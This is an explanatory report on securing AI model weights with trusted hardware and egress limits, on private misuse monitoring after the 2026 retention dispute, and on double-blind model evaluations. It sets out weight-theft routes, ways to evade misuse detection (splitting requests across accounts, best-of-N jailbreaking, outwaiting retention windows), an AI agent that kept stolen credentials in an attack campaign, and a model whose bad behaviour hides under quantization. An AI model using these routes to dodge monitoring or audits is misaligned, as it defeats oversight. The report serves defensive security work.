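A backup of the weights is safe if it stays encrypted under a key that only an approved TEE can obtain. If an engineer also saves an unencrypted copy in case the key is lost, a thief can steal that copy instead. RAND says that any less secure copy undoes even comprehensive security elsewhere.

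### Locking the developer out

The strictest proposal comes from Pattern Labs and Anthropic, who suggest that the owner of a model that needs SL4 or SL5 might keep its weights confidential from the start of training, even from its own staff. A training program inside a TEE would generate the key and encrypt the weights before saving them. Researchers could then send prompts, start approved training jobs or run approved analyses, but no one could access the weights directly.

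An employee who is bribed or threatened would then have no weights to hand over. Whoever approves the code could still take them, because a signed program could write the weights to a disk. The SL5 draft therefore requires two people to authorise critical operations on the weights.

RAND's SL5 also rules out any other way of recovering the key. The developer would have to keep the key in several TEEs, because it would lose the model if every TEE holding the key failed.

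Restricting access also slows research, and RAND's experts disagreed about how far to restrict it. Some said weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with access, for instance to a few dozen. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Good software interfaces reduce the conflict between security and research, because many researchers need to use the weights but few need to copy them.

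### Four ways to take the file

A malicious administrator at the cloud company can't directly read the TEE's memory. An administrator at the AI company may not need to, because anyone allowed to edit the key service's rules can in effect decrypt the weights. Administrators can also exploit careless settings, such as a debugging mode that lets them watch the program in the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. A technician who can reach the server can also try the physical attacks.

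TEEs help most against an intruder who has taken over the cloud host, the kind of attacker they were designed for. The intruder gets the encrypted file and controls everything that enters or leaves the TEE. If the program in the TEE fails to check certificates properly, the intruder can pose as the key service. The intruder may also trigger a bug in that program by sending malformed messages, so developers should give it as few outside connections and third-party libraries as possible.

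A flaw in the attested code is more serious because that code handles the decrypted weights. For example, a bug in how it reads prompts could let an attacker run commands inside the TEE while its attestation stays valid. After fixing the bug, the developer also has to stop the key service from accepting the old version. Otherwise, an intruder can launch that version, obtain the key and exploit the bug.

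A compromised host might also make an AI chip leak the weights by arranging small operations, each approved and harmless on its own, in a particular order. Thiergart and colleagues say current products lack a defence against this. The chip could accept only approved sequences, or the developer could merge many small operations into a few large ones and check those.

Confidential computing does not protect copies of the weights outside the TEE, such as an old training checkpoint, a file on a researcher's server or a backup at another site. A developer has to prevent such copies, or find and delete them, with ordinary security measures. RAND already asks companies at SL2 to either block copies that break their security rules or regularly search their networks for them.

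### Limiting what leaves the building

Model weights are far larger than the answers a model produces, so a developer can make theft slow, even if every other defence fails, by capping how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. This method is called egress limiting. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) states that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network, however they broke in.

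Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the connection carries one megabit per second:

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000 bits per second = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days

The thief would have to use the entire connection for those three months without being noticed, leaving no room for real answers. A thief who used only a tenth of the capacity would need two and a half years. The SL5 draft calls for hardware to enforce the cap, so that an intruder who controls the servers can't raise it. The cap also works on encrypted traffic, because the hardware can count bits without reading them.

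RAND's experts argued heatedly about limiting outbound bandwidth. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. Who is right depends partly on how many people the model serves. If a token takes four bytes and a user receives 50 tokens per second, each user needs 1,600 bits per second, so one megabit per second can serve 625 users at once. That would be enough for a research team. A chatbot answering a million people at once would need 1.6 gigabits per second, and at that speed a terabyte of data could leave in 83 minutes.

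The limit also has to apply to all sites combined. If ten data centres each hold a full copy of the weights and are each allowed to send out one megabit per second, a thief could take a different tenth from each and finish in nine days.

Several proposals would make a low limit easier to live with:

- *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing the answers, because text usually compresses far better than weights do. If compression cut the traffic to a quarter, the developer could cut the limit to a quarter as well, and 93 days would become about 370.
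- It also suggests that the most capable model answer only short questions from a weaker model, which would write the full text for the user.
- Thiergart and colleagues would delete a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer crosses the boundary.
- *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends that every outgoing message match an incoming request, so that a hidden program can't start sending data by itself.

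*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that thieves can weaken upload limits by compressing the weights, though it still ranks these limits among the simplest and most effective defences. The SL5 draft has not settled on a number for its limit. The limit also makes it hard to train one model across distant sites, because any data above it must travel on encrypted disks. A network limit doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk, so the building also needs searches and guards.

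### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also imitate a model without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor sends the model many prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to respond the same way. The new model may reproduce much of what made the original valuable or dangerous, though it isn't an exact copy and the imitator has to pay for the training. The imitator also decides which safeguards to include.

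A TEE can't prevent this kind of imitation, because answers are supposed to leave it. Egress limits don't help much either. A billion tokens of answers, at four bytes each, come to 4 gigabytes, which would pass through the one-megabit connection in about nine hours. Whether a billion tokens would be enough depends on which abilities the imitator wants to copy.

All the available defences restrict the model's answers or the people asking for them. RAND's SL3 limits how many requests one account can make. Gekker and colleagues suggest showing users less (for instance, hiding the model's reasoning and its probabilities for alternative words), adding some noise to the outputs, and looking for patterns of requests that resemble distillation. Each has drawbacks for honest users, and the last requires a person or program to look at the prompts. Gekker and colleagues call the problem unsolved for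 many uses of AI, and say it would need solving even with a perfect secure weight module.

### Weights on a customer's machines

Some governments and companies want to run a developer's model on hardware that they control, which leaves the developer with a contract but no technical means of enforcing it. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a proposal from OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing. Its Weight Custody Manifest lets a developer sign a list of conditions for decrypting its weights. The customer's machine receives the key only if its attestation meets those conditions, and the developer can withdraw access later.

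OPAQUE released the standard in September 2026 as a developer preview, with a public test suite of 91 cases. The public demonstration is little evidence of security on real machines, because it runs both sides of the exchange in one ordinary program, with synthetic attestation evidence and a placeholder key. The test suite skips the cryptographic checks on GPUs, and passing it shows that the protocol's logic works as written. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in two companies' clouds, but this is the vendor's own account.

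The hardware is the harder problem. Pogorelec notes that a valid signature doesn't show whether it came from the chip or from an attacker who had extracted the chip's key, and OPAQUE does not claim to have solved this. The customer controls the building, so no guard would stop a memory-bus attack. Withdrawing access would stop the machine from getting the key again, but it wouldn't recover weights the customer had already copied. For now, the standard could deter a customer who has a reputation to lose or little technical skill, but a developer shouldn't rely on it against a hostile state.

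### What developers have deployed

There is much less public information about how AI companies protect model weights in practice than about proposed protections. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* reports, citing Anthropic, that the company uses egress limits. Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs describes a reference design and does not claim that Claude runs on it. The SL5 draft's requirements are not binding, and although it thanks security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, it says this doesn't imply endorsement.

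WhatsApp and Apple run AI services in TEEs, but they built these services to keep their own staff from seeing users' data. A service can do that even if the company stores readable copies of the model weights elsewhere.

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most frontier developers are finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. The companies don't publish their levels, but if the guess is right, most of them haven't finished the more basic work RAND recommends of reducing the number of copies of the weights and the number of people who can access them.

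## Can a provider detect misuse in conversations its staff cannot read?

Providers defend against misuse through ordinary accounts by looking for harmful requests and closing the accounts that send them. But many businesses buy AI services on condition of zero data retention (ZDR), a provider's promise not to keep prompts and answers after processing a request. An attacker can split one attack into requests that are each harmless alone and spread them over many sessions and accounts. Without stored prompts and answers, the provider can't connect those requests.

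Software can search for misuse in conversations that no employee of the provider reads, and OpenAI and Anthropic both began offering this to businesses in 2026. It is much less clear who should decide whether a conversation the software flags is actually misuse.

### Why one request is not enough

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security engineers have good reasons to ask either question, but together the questions might be preparation for a break-in.

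Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker and that attackers make a certain kind of request twice as often as everyone else. One such request doubles the odds that its sender is an attacker to about 2 in 100,000, which is too low for any provider to act on. Twenty independent clues of that strength multiply the original odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, to roughly 10 to 1 in favour of an attacker. If the attacker spreads the requests over twenty accounts, each account shows only one clue. Evidence builds up more slowly in practice because real clues aren't independent, since a legitimate engineer who makes one of these requests will probably make the others too.

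Some misuse may become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one gets past the model's safeguards. Espionage and extortion campaigns are other possible examples. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that Anthropic documented an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

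A provider could keep only a running score for each account and delete the text. That would catch the user with twenty clues, but the score wouldn't show whether two accounts were asking about the same target. The provider also couldn't go back and look for a kind of attack it learned about a week later. Both tasks require the conversations, or at least a detailed summary of them.

### The retention dispute of 2026

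On June 9, Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of prompts and answers for its most capable models, which it calls Mythos-class. They include Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but extra safeguards. The rule affected organisations that had zero data retention (ZDR), since Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations. Anthropic says that by default no employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it through a controlled process, for instance after an automated system flags it. Each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless it has been flagged or the law requires keeping it.

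Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and wrote in a risk report that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one. Many regulated companies accepted the security argument but still couldn't use the models. They would have had to tell their own customers that Anthropic now held data, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Some also have to control who sees privileged legal material or drug-safety reports.

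On August 19, OpenAI previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing (*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the content on OpenAI's machines, encrypted with the customer's keys. In both versions, OpenAI receives a signal with the category and severity of a suspected problem, but its staff can't see the conversation.

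On September 1, Anthropic announced a similar arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys and access rules. Automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers.

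Anthropic also let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with ZDR until the new system was ready. It later extended the offer to Fable 5.2, released in November, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Anthropic had called retention essential, but it was now waiving the rule for selected customers. It still checked each of their requests as it came in and could withdraw the waiver, but it gave up the checks across requests that had justified the rule. Anthropic may have judged these customers low risk, or it may have been unwilling to lose them.

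Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta on November 23. Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, reports that customers must still keep their prompts and answers for 30 days, but can do so in their own cloud accounts. "Zero data retention" now means that the provider promises not to hold this record, whereas under the older arrangement nobody had to keep one for the provider's safety checks.

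*OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that two days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the closed test of Private Inference, which uses confidential computing to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI during processing. It also says that OpenAI started rolling out Private Safety Processing in September. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed how Private Inference works, who was testing it, when it would launch or what it would cost.

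OpenAI promised a technical white paper on Private Safety Processing for September but does not appear to have published one by late November. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that until the paper came out, nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's claim that it can trace patterns without its staff reading anything.

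### Who holds the data, and who can read it?

The table compares the four arrangements as the companies and the press have described them.

| | Anthropic's 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the conversations are stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | On the customer's infrastructure, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account | It protects processing, and OpenAI pairs it with the other system for safety checks |
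| Who holds the keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer | Not disclosed |
| What software reads them | Anthropic's automated safety systems | OpenAI's automated safety systems | Anthropic's safety software, which the cloud provider runs in some versions | The model, inside isolated hardware |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer in full, and OpenAI by category and severity | The customer, and Anthropic without the conversation | Depends on the safety system used with it |
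| Who can investigate | Approved Anthropic reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares the content | The customer | Depends on the safety system used with it |
| What enforces the promise | Policy, access controls and a protected log | Policy and encryption, with no mention of attested hardware | Policy and encryption, with no mention of attested hardware | Confidential computing, with details undisclosed |

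A customer who holds the encryption keys must still let the safety software use them, because the software has to decrypt conversations to search them. On an ordinary server, this exposes the text to administrators. Holding the keys protects the stored records and lets the customer see when someone uses a key and cut off access, but it doesn't show what the software does with the decrypted text. For that, the customer relies on the provider's word, or on attestation if the provider offers it.

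The company running the software also varies by platform. Help Net Security reports that on Amazon Bedrock and in Google's managed version of Claude, the cloud provider operates the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. Customers who use Anthropic's own platform depend on Anthropic to ensure that only automated systems can access their data.

Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) finds further limits in the documentation. On Anthropic's platform, the new protection covers requests through the main programming interface, but doesn't automatically cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. The stored records can include the model's reasoning as well as prompts and answers. The customer owns the storage and the keys, but its employees can't read the records directly because they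 are in a protected format. This could stop an employee from browsing colleagues' conversations, but investigators then need another way to see what an alert is about, such as the company's own logs.

### Running the safety check inside a TEE

A TEE could let customers check the safety software instead of relying on a promise about it. A provider could add a classifier to a private AI service like those of Apple, Google and WhatsApp. A classifier is a program, often a small AI model, that sorts conversations into categories such as "harmless" and "probable cyberattack".

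1. The user's app checks the TEE's attestation and sends an encrypted prompt. Inside, the model writes an answer and the classifier reads the exchange.
2. If this single exchange is clearly dangerous, the program withholds the answer.
3. Otherwise, the program encrypts a record of the exchange and stores it outside, on the provider's or the customer's disks. Only an approved monitoring program can get the key.
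4. From time to time, the monitoring program starts in a TEE, proves its identity through attestation and receives the key. It decrypts the records from many sessions and examines them together.
5. It sends out a message in a fixed format, with an account number, one of ten categories and one of four levels of severity. Then it erases the readable text.

An alert's category and severity allow only 10 × 4 = 40 different messages, or a little over 5 bits of information. A prompt of 1,000 characters takes about 8,000 bits, so the approved program can't fit the prompt into an alert.

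Even one bit of output per person can do harm, for example if a classifier flags members of a banned political party. The provider could also run many classifiers over the same conversation. Twenty yes-or-no results can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to identify the employee or medical condition a conversation is about. The key service should therefore release keys only to versions of the program listed in a public log, and the program should limit how many alerts it sends.

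These restrictions make it harder to respond to new attacks. If attackers change their methods, the provider wants a new classifier running within a day, before outside reviewers have had time to study it. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists software updates, appeals and incident handling among the open challenges for private safety checks on AI services.

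Publishing the classifier would also let an attacker test thousands of prompts on a private copy and send only those that pass. A provider could instead publish the program that controls the output and keep the classifier's weights encrypted. Customers could then verify how much information leaves the TEE, but not what triggers an alarm. An independent auditor could examine the weights and sign their hash, though customers would then have to trust the auditor.

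Whoever stores the encrypted records could also delete the incriminating ones. To guard against this, the provider could keep a hash of each encrypted record, and the monitoring program could report any missing records.

A stored history also makes a break-in worse. If an attacker forges an attestation, as researchers have done with stolen chip keys, the key service might release the key to a month of conversations. Without the history, the attacker would get only the conversations that pass through the machine during the attack. Separate keys for each customer would limit the damage.

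### Ten abusers among a million accounts

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms when abusers are rare. If 10 of a million accounts belong to abusers, a classifier that catches 99% of abusers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag about 10 abusers and 1,000 innocent users.

True alerts: 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10
False alerts: 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

Only 10 of the 1,010 flagged accounts belong to abusers. Reviewers who can read the conversations can identify them. At ten minutes per alert, this takes about 168 hours, or a week for four people. If nobody can read the conversations, the provider can either close all 1,010 accounts, including those of 1,000 innocent users, or leave the abusers' accounts open.

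The provider could also set a stricter threshold. If that cut false alarms to 0.001% and detection to 50%, there would be about 5 true alerts and 10 false ones, so the provider would miss half of the abusers and most of the people it flagged would still be innocent. A second classifier with the original error rates would reduce the false alerts to about one, but only if the two classifiers made unrelated mistakes. In practice they would often make the same ones. For example, both would flag a tester whom a company has hired to break into its systems, and the quickest way to distinguish the tester from a real attacker may be to ask for the contract.

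When an alert is uncertain, the provider can take a milder step, such as asking for proof of identity or limiting the account to a weaker model. This harms innocent users less, but a determined attacker might pass the check or open another account.

Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers review the alerts. If the million accounts belonged to 1,000 companies of equal size, each company would have about one false alert to examine, and its security staff could ask the employee about it. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that an alert, called a Safety Case, contains information such as the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. The customer's team reviews the transcripts and reports back to Anthropic. For an honest company, this may work better than review by strangers because its own staff know who is supposed to be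 testing what. However, Help Net Security notes that the company now has to provide staff to handle the alerts.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI can decide on enforcement from the category and severity alone. A customer who appeals may choose to share relevant information. In the example, about 1,000 innocent users could have to choose between showing OpenAI a confidential conversation and risking their access. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* says OpenAI gave few details about how it would handle false alarms.

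Legal obligations can also override a provider's promise that no employee will look at customer content. OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR).

### What the provider can no longer investigate

Whether a customer can be trusted to investigate depends on who is misusing the model. A company whose credentials were stolen by criminals has good reason to respond. Anthropic says that it has seen such thefts and that they are hard to detect without monitoring traffic, because each request may look normal. A company also usually wants to know if one of its employees is planning a crime. But if the company itself is malicious, or is only a front for a hostile state, the alert goes to the culprits, who then know to change their methods.

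Anthropic can still notice this to some extent. Metz reports that it also receives an alert, though it can't access the conversations. In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 accounts would expect about one false alert. If it had twenty and dismissed them all, Anthropic could become suspicious. But a cybersecurity firm might produce the same pattern through legitimate work, and Anthropic would have little beyond the customer's explanation to tell the two apart. It could demand the transcripts as a condition of further service, but the customer would then lose some of the privacy it signed up for.

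Both systems are only for businesses that the providers accept as eligible, which should exclude many criminals. Individual subscribers to ChatGPT or Claude don't get them. The remaining danger comes from malicious organisations that can pass the eligibility check and from honest companies that prefer not to investigate possible misuse closely. For example, if a customer's AI agent broke into another firm's computers, the customer might be tempted to close the case without telling anyone.

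Separate storage also makes it harder to connect accounts at different companies. An attacker with stolen credentials from five firms could send a fifth of the requests through each, and no firm would see the whole attack. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither explains in its announcement how it would compare conversations from different customers. A monitoring program in a TEE could in principle receive keys from all five firms and examine their records together, but only if the firms agreed.

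The best argument for Anthropic's original rule is that a provider that holds the records can search them all at once, and its reviewers can notice a kind of attack that no engineer has written a classifier for. They can also investigate further without the suspect's help. Under the June policy, few people had this access, and a log recorded each use. The drawback is that the secrets of customers who have done nothing wrong stay on someone else's servers for a month.

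The argument supports keeping some history but doesn't establish how much. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic never showed why 30 days was right and hadn't said how long its rolling window was. If an attacker waited 31 days between steps, a 30-day record would never contain more than one of them. Waiting that long would slow an attack greatly, which has some value, but a state-backed group might accept the delay.

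### Does private monitoring make surveillance easier?

Tetali rejects the assumption that safety requires broad visibility into users' data. He argues that encryption, confidential computing and attestation can support strong safeguards without routine human access and, unlike a policy alone, offer guarantees that outsiders can audit. He works for a company that sells such a system, but the dispute over retention gives his argument some support. Regulated companies resisted a rule that had Anthropic hold their records, and many of them have welcomed monitoring that lets them hold the records themselves. If they would otherwise have insisted on ordinary ZDR, private monitoring gives the safety systems more information to use.

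Keeping conversations unreadable to the provider also protects people from other parties. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites a copyright lawsuit in which OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats for the New York Times. A provider without the key could not have produced readable chats, although a court could still seek them from the customer who holds the key. The essay also cautions that users of these services must trust the abuse-monitoring systems.

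Critics fear that private monitoring will make surveillance easier to accept. Once every conversation passes through a classifier, a government can demand that it flag another category of content, and the provider can still truthfully say that no human reads anyone's messages. People who would object to an official reading their chats may not object to software that reports only a label such as "category 7, severity 3", even though the consequences for the person reported could be the same. Critics of trusted hardware also point out that companies have long used it to enforce copy protection and control what people can run on their own devices.

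Yew, Qin and Venkatasubramanian (2024), in *You Still See Me*, make a related argument about the data used to build AI systems. They assume that privacy technologies work as intended, and still find that companies can use them to combine more information about people while staying outside data protection laws. They cite, for example, a deal in which Google and Mastercard used secure multi-party computation to combine user data. Federated learning and homomorphic encryption can also make it unclear who is legally responsible for collecting data. The paper shows that hiding data from a company's staff need not limit what the company learns or does, but it doesn't cover misuse detection, so it doesn't show that private safety checks will spread in the same way.

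Yew and colleagues contrast this with a project that measured pay gaps in Boston, whose participants knew in advance which data it would use and which calculation it would run. An AI provider could meet much of that standard by publishing its list of forbidden categories, announcing changes before they take effect and having auditors confirm that the classifiers match the list. Attestation could then show that the provider is running those classifiers. These measures couldn't stop a legislature from adding a category, but users would find out about the change.

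The objection is also stronger for some users than for others. Providers already store many consumers' conversations and can search them for anything, so moving the search into a TEE with a fixed list of categories would reduce surveillance. For businesses with ordinary ZDR, the provider keeps no history, so even the most private of these systems would mean more monitoring.

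## Can outsiders test a model without seeing it?

Developers rarely give an outside evaluator their model's weights, because the evaluator could leak them. The evaluator also has good reason to hide its test questions from the developer, because detailed questions about making weapons can be dangerous in themselves, and a developer that trains on the questions, even by accident, makes the results unreliable. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. Its maker, Scale AI, withholds the data because models overfit to widely distributed tests.

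Usually the evaluator compromises by sending its questions through the developer's ordinary interface and relying on a contract or the developer's promise not to log them. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of 31 models. They know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights so it could keep a benchmark secret.

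A developer and an outside tester can also use a host they both trust. In July 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, opened a program in which developers submit models for testing on datasets they can't see, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*. With a TEE, the two sides could run the test on a machine that neither of them can read.

### How an attestable audit works

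Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a protocol for this at the University of Cambridge and built a prototype.

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and the dataset. The developer sees neither.
2. A TEE starts from a published software image and attests to it.
3. The developer and the auditor each check the attestation. The developer then uploads its encrypted weights, and the auditor uploads its encrypted code and questions.
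4. The TEE decrypts and hashes everything. It runs the test in a sandbox, a closed-off area that stops either side's code from interfering with the hashes.
5. The test code produces one overall result, R. The TEE signs a statement that binds R to the hashes of the weights, the code and the dataset, and publishes it in a public log.
6. To serve users, the developer loads its weights into another TEE, which has fetched the statement from the log. This TEE hashes the weights and stops if the hash differs from the one in the statement.
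7. A user sends an encrypted prompt. With the answer comes a signed statement covering the hash of the weights, the prompt, the answer and R.

The developer has to let code it can't read run next to its decrypted weights. The weights are protected because the code can output very little. If R is the number of correct answers out of 500, it has 501 possible values and carries about 9 bits. The prototype's model has 8 billion weights of 4 bits each, or 32 billion bits, so extracting them through R would take an auditor more than three billion audits. The TEE's software has to enforce that format, because test code with unrestricted output could print the weights.

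Steps 6 and 7 connect the tested model to the deployed one. They would expose a developer that passed the audit with a careful model and then served a different one, whether deliberately or by mistake. A user who gets a harmful answer can take the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audited model wrote it. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

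An optional step weakens this connection. If the model is too big for the TEE, the developer can first quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits. A TEE does the conversion and signs a statement that the small model came from the large one. The developer may then deploy the large model and present the small one's audit as a valid approximation. But the statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. A dishonest developer could in principle train a model whose bad behaviour disappears when quantized.

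### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, quantized to 4 bits, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE, using CPU cores instead of a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects), a summarization test, and ToxicChat (real conversations used to test whether a model produces toxic text). They compared the results with those from the same model on an ordinary server and from a 16-bit version on a GPU.

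| | Enclave, 4 cores | Ordinary server, 4 cores | NVIDIA L40S GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic outputs on ToxicChat | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Similarity of summaries to the reference (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |

At these speeds, 100,000 tokens take about 15 hours in the enclave and 8 minutes on the GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of GPU inference, but this is the ratio for the ordinary server. At the paper's prices, the enclave costs about 48 times as much as the GPU.

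Most of the overhead comes from working without a GPU. The enclave slowed the model by only a tenth, but it required a larger rented machine, which doubled the hourly price. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with confidential computing to reduce the overhead to about five times. Later measurements on such GPUs showed losses of a few percent for long answers, which suggests that this estimate was too high.

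### The pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute

One team played every role in the Cambridge prototype. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes how the UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute), Anthropic and OpenMined tried out an evaluation between separate organisations in 2024.

Anthropic and the institute used stand-ins for the model and the test data. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an open model from 2019, and the institute supplied a five-row sample of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset. OpenMined supplied PySyft, its software for letting one organisation run approved code on another's data. The TEE combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU in Microsoft's cloud, so neither Anthropic nor the institute owned the machine.

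Each side published a mock version of its asset, with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code against the mocks and submitted it with rules on how the code could use the real assets. Both organisations reviewed and signed it. The TEE then received the real model and data, ran the code, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on one call. Moving the assets, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest of the time writing, checking and approving. Participants found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the lock icon in a web browser, which shows that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates.

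The pilot was far from a frontier-scale evaluation. Even the largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and fits easily on one GPU, and five questions are too few to measure anything. The researcher could also see the model's whole architecture, which a company would normally want to hide. If a model runs on a cluster of GPUs, the timing of messages between them might also reveal how it is built. OpenMined acknowledges in its 2026 account, *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the pilot missed its central goal of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

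### The pilots with Google's Gemini

OpenMined reached that goal in the summer of 2026, when Google DeepMind let two outside bodies test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in a TEE on Google's cloud, with an Intel processor and one H100. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes independent audits, used reserve questions from the AILuminate safety benchmark that no model had ever processed. The questions covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

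In these pilots, both sides had code to hide as well as data. Google regards its inference software as a trade secret, and an evaluator may not want to reveal how it analyses answers. *Double Blind Evals* proposes that each side show most of its code and black out the rest. A checking tool confirms that the hidden passages call only functions on an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the TEE, so the hidden code can't either. An evaluator can therefore approve the code without reading it.

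Google could not fully follow this design. Rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts would have taken too much engineering, so some of the code could not be inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knew this and accepted it. Outsiders also can't reproduce individual builds of the TEE's operating system, because the builds use private signing keys.

Google owned the model and ran the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. Trask, Messing and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, argue that a cloud provider would have to collude with the chip maker to break the guarantee. The TEE.fail attack contradicts this, since it needed only the kind of access that a cloud provider has and no help from Intel. Nothing suggests that Google broke the guarantee, and AVERI could reasonably trust it not to. But an evaluator that distrusts the developer should insist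 on a machine in somebody else's building, as the 2024 pilot had.

The published results cover only the method and include no safety score. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers to its questions, then gave Google a confidential report. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses money from frontier AI companies, though it accepts credits for using their models, including Google DeepMind's.

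The model was also an easy case because it ran on a single GPU. Google had released it a year earlier as the fastest and cheapest of its generation. The largest models would need several GPUs, perhaps in several servers, and Trask, Messing and colleagues name that as their next step. They cite NVIDIA's figure of less than 5% for the overhead but don't report their own measurement. As in 2024, they found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

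In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) expect double-blind evaluation to matter most for tests of hacking ability and tests by government bodies. NIST announced in *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) that the US government's AI testing centre had signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March, but it did not mention any particular test.

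### Proofs of scores and certificates of training

A zero-knowledge proof can certify a model's score without a trusted chip. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2024 method by South and colleagues in which a developer commits to a model's weights, runs the model on a dataset and proves that the committed model produced the outputs. Anyone can then check the score, and later check that an answer came from the same model.

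But such a proof doesn't hide the questions from the developer. If the auditor reveals them only after the developer has committed to its weights, the developer can't train that model on them. It could still train the next model on them, so the auditor would need new questions every time, and the developer would still see any dangerous questions. Proofs are also slow. At zkLLM's 388 seconds per run, 500 multiple-choice questions would take about 54 hours.

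Neither method shows where the weights came from. The French company Mithril Security built AICert to do this by extending measured boot to training. A security chip records hashes of the training code, the data and the finished weights, and signs a certificate that ties them together. The certificate contains no score, and it doesn't show that the data was harmless, since a poisoned dataset can be hashed like any other. But if an investigator finds planted records in a dataset, certificates would show which models were trained on it.

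| Method | What it binds together | Who can read the test questions |
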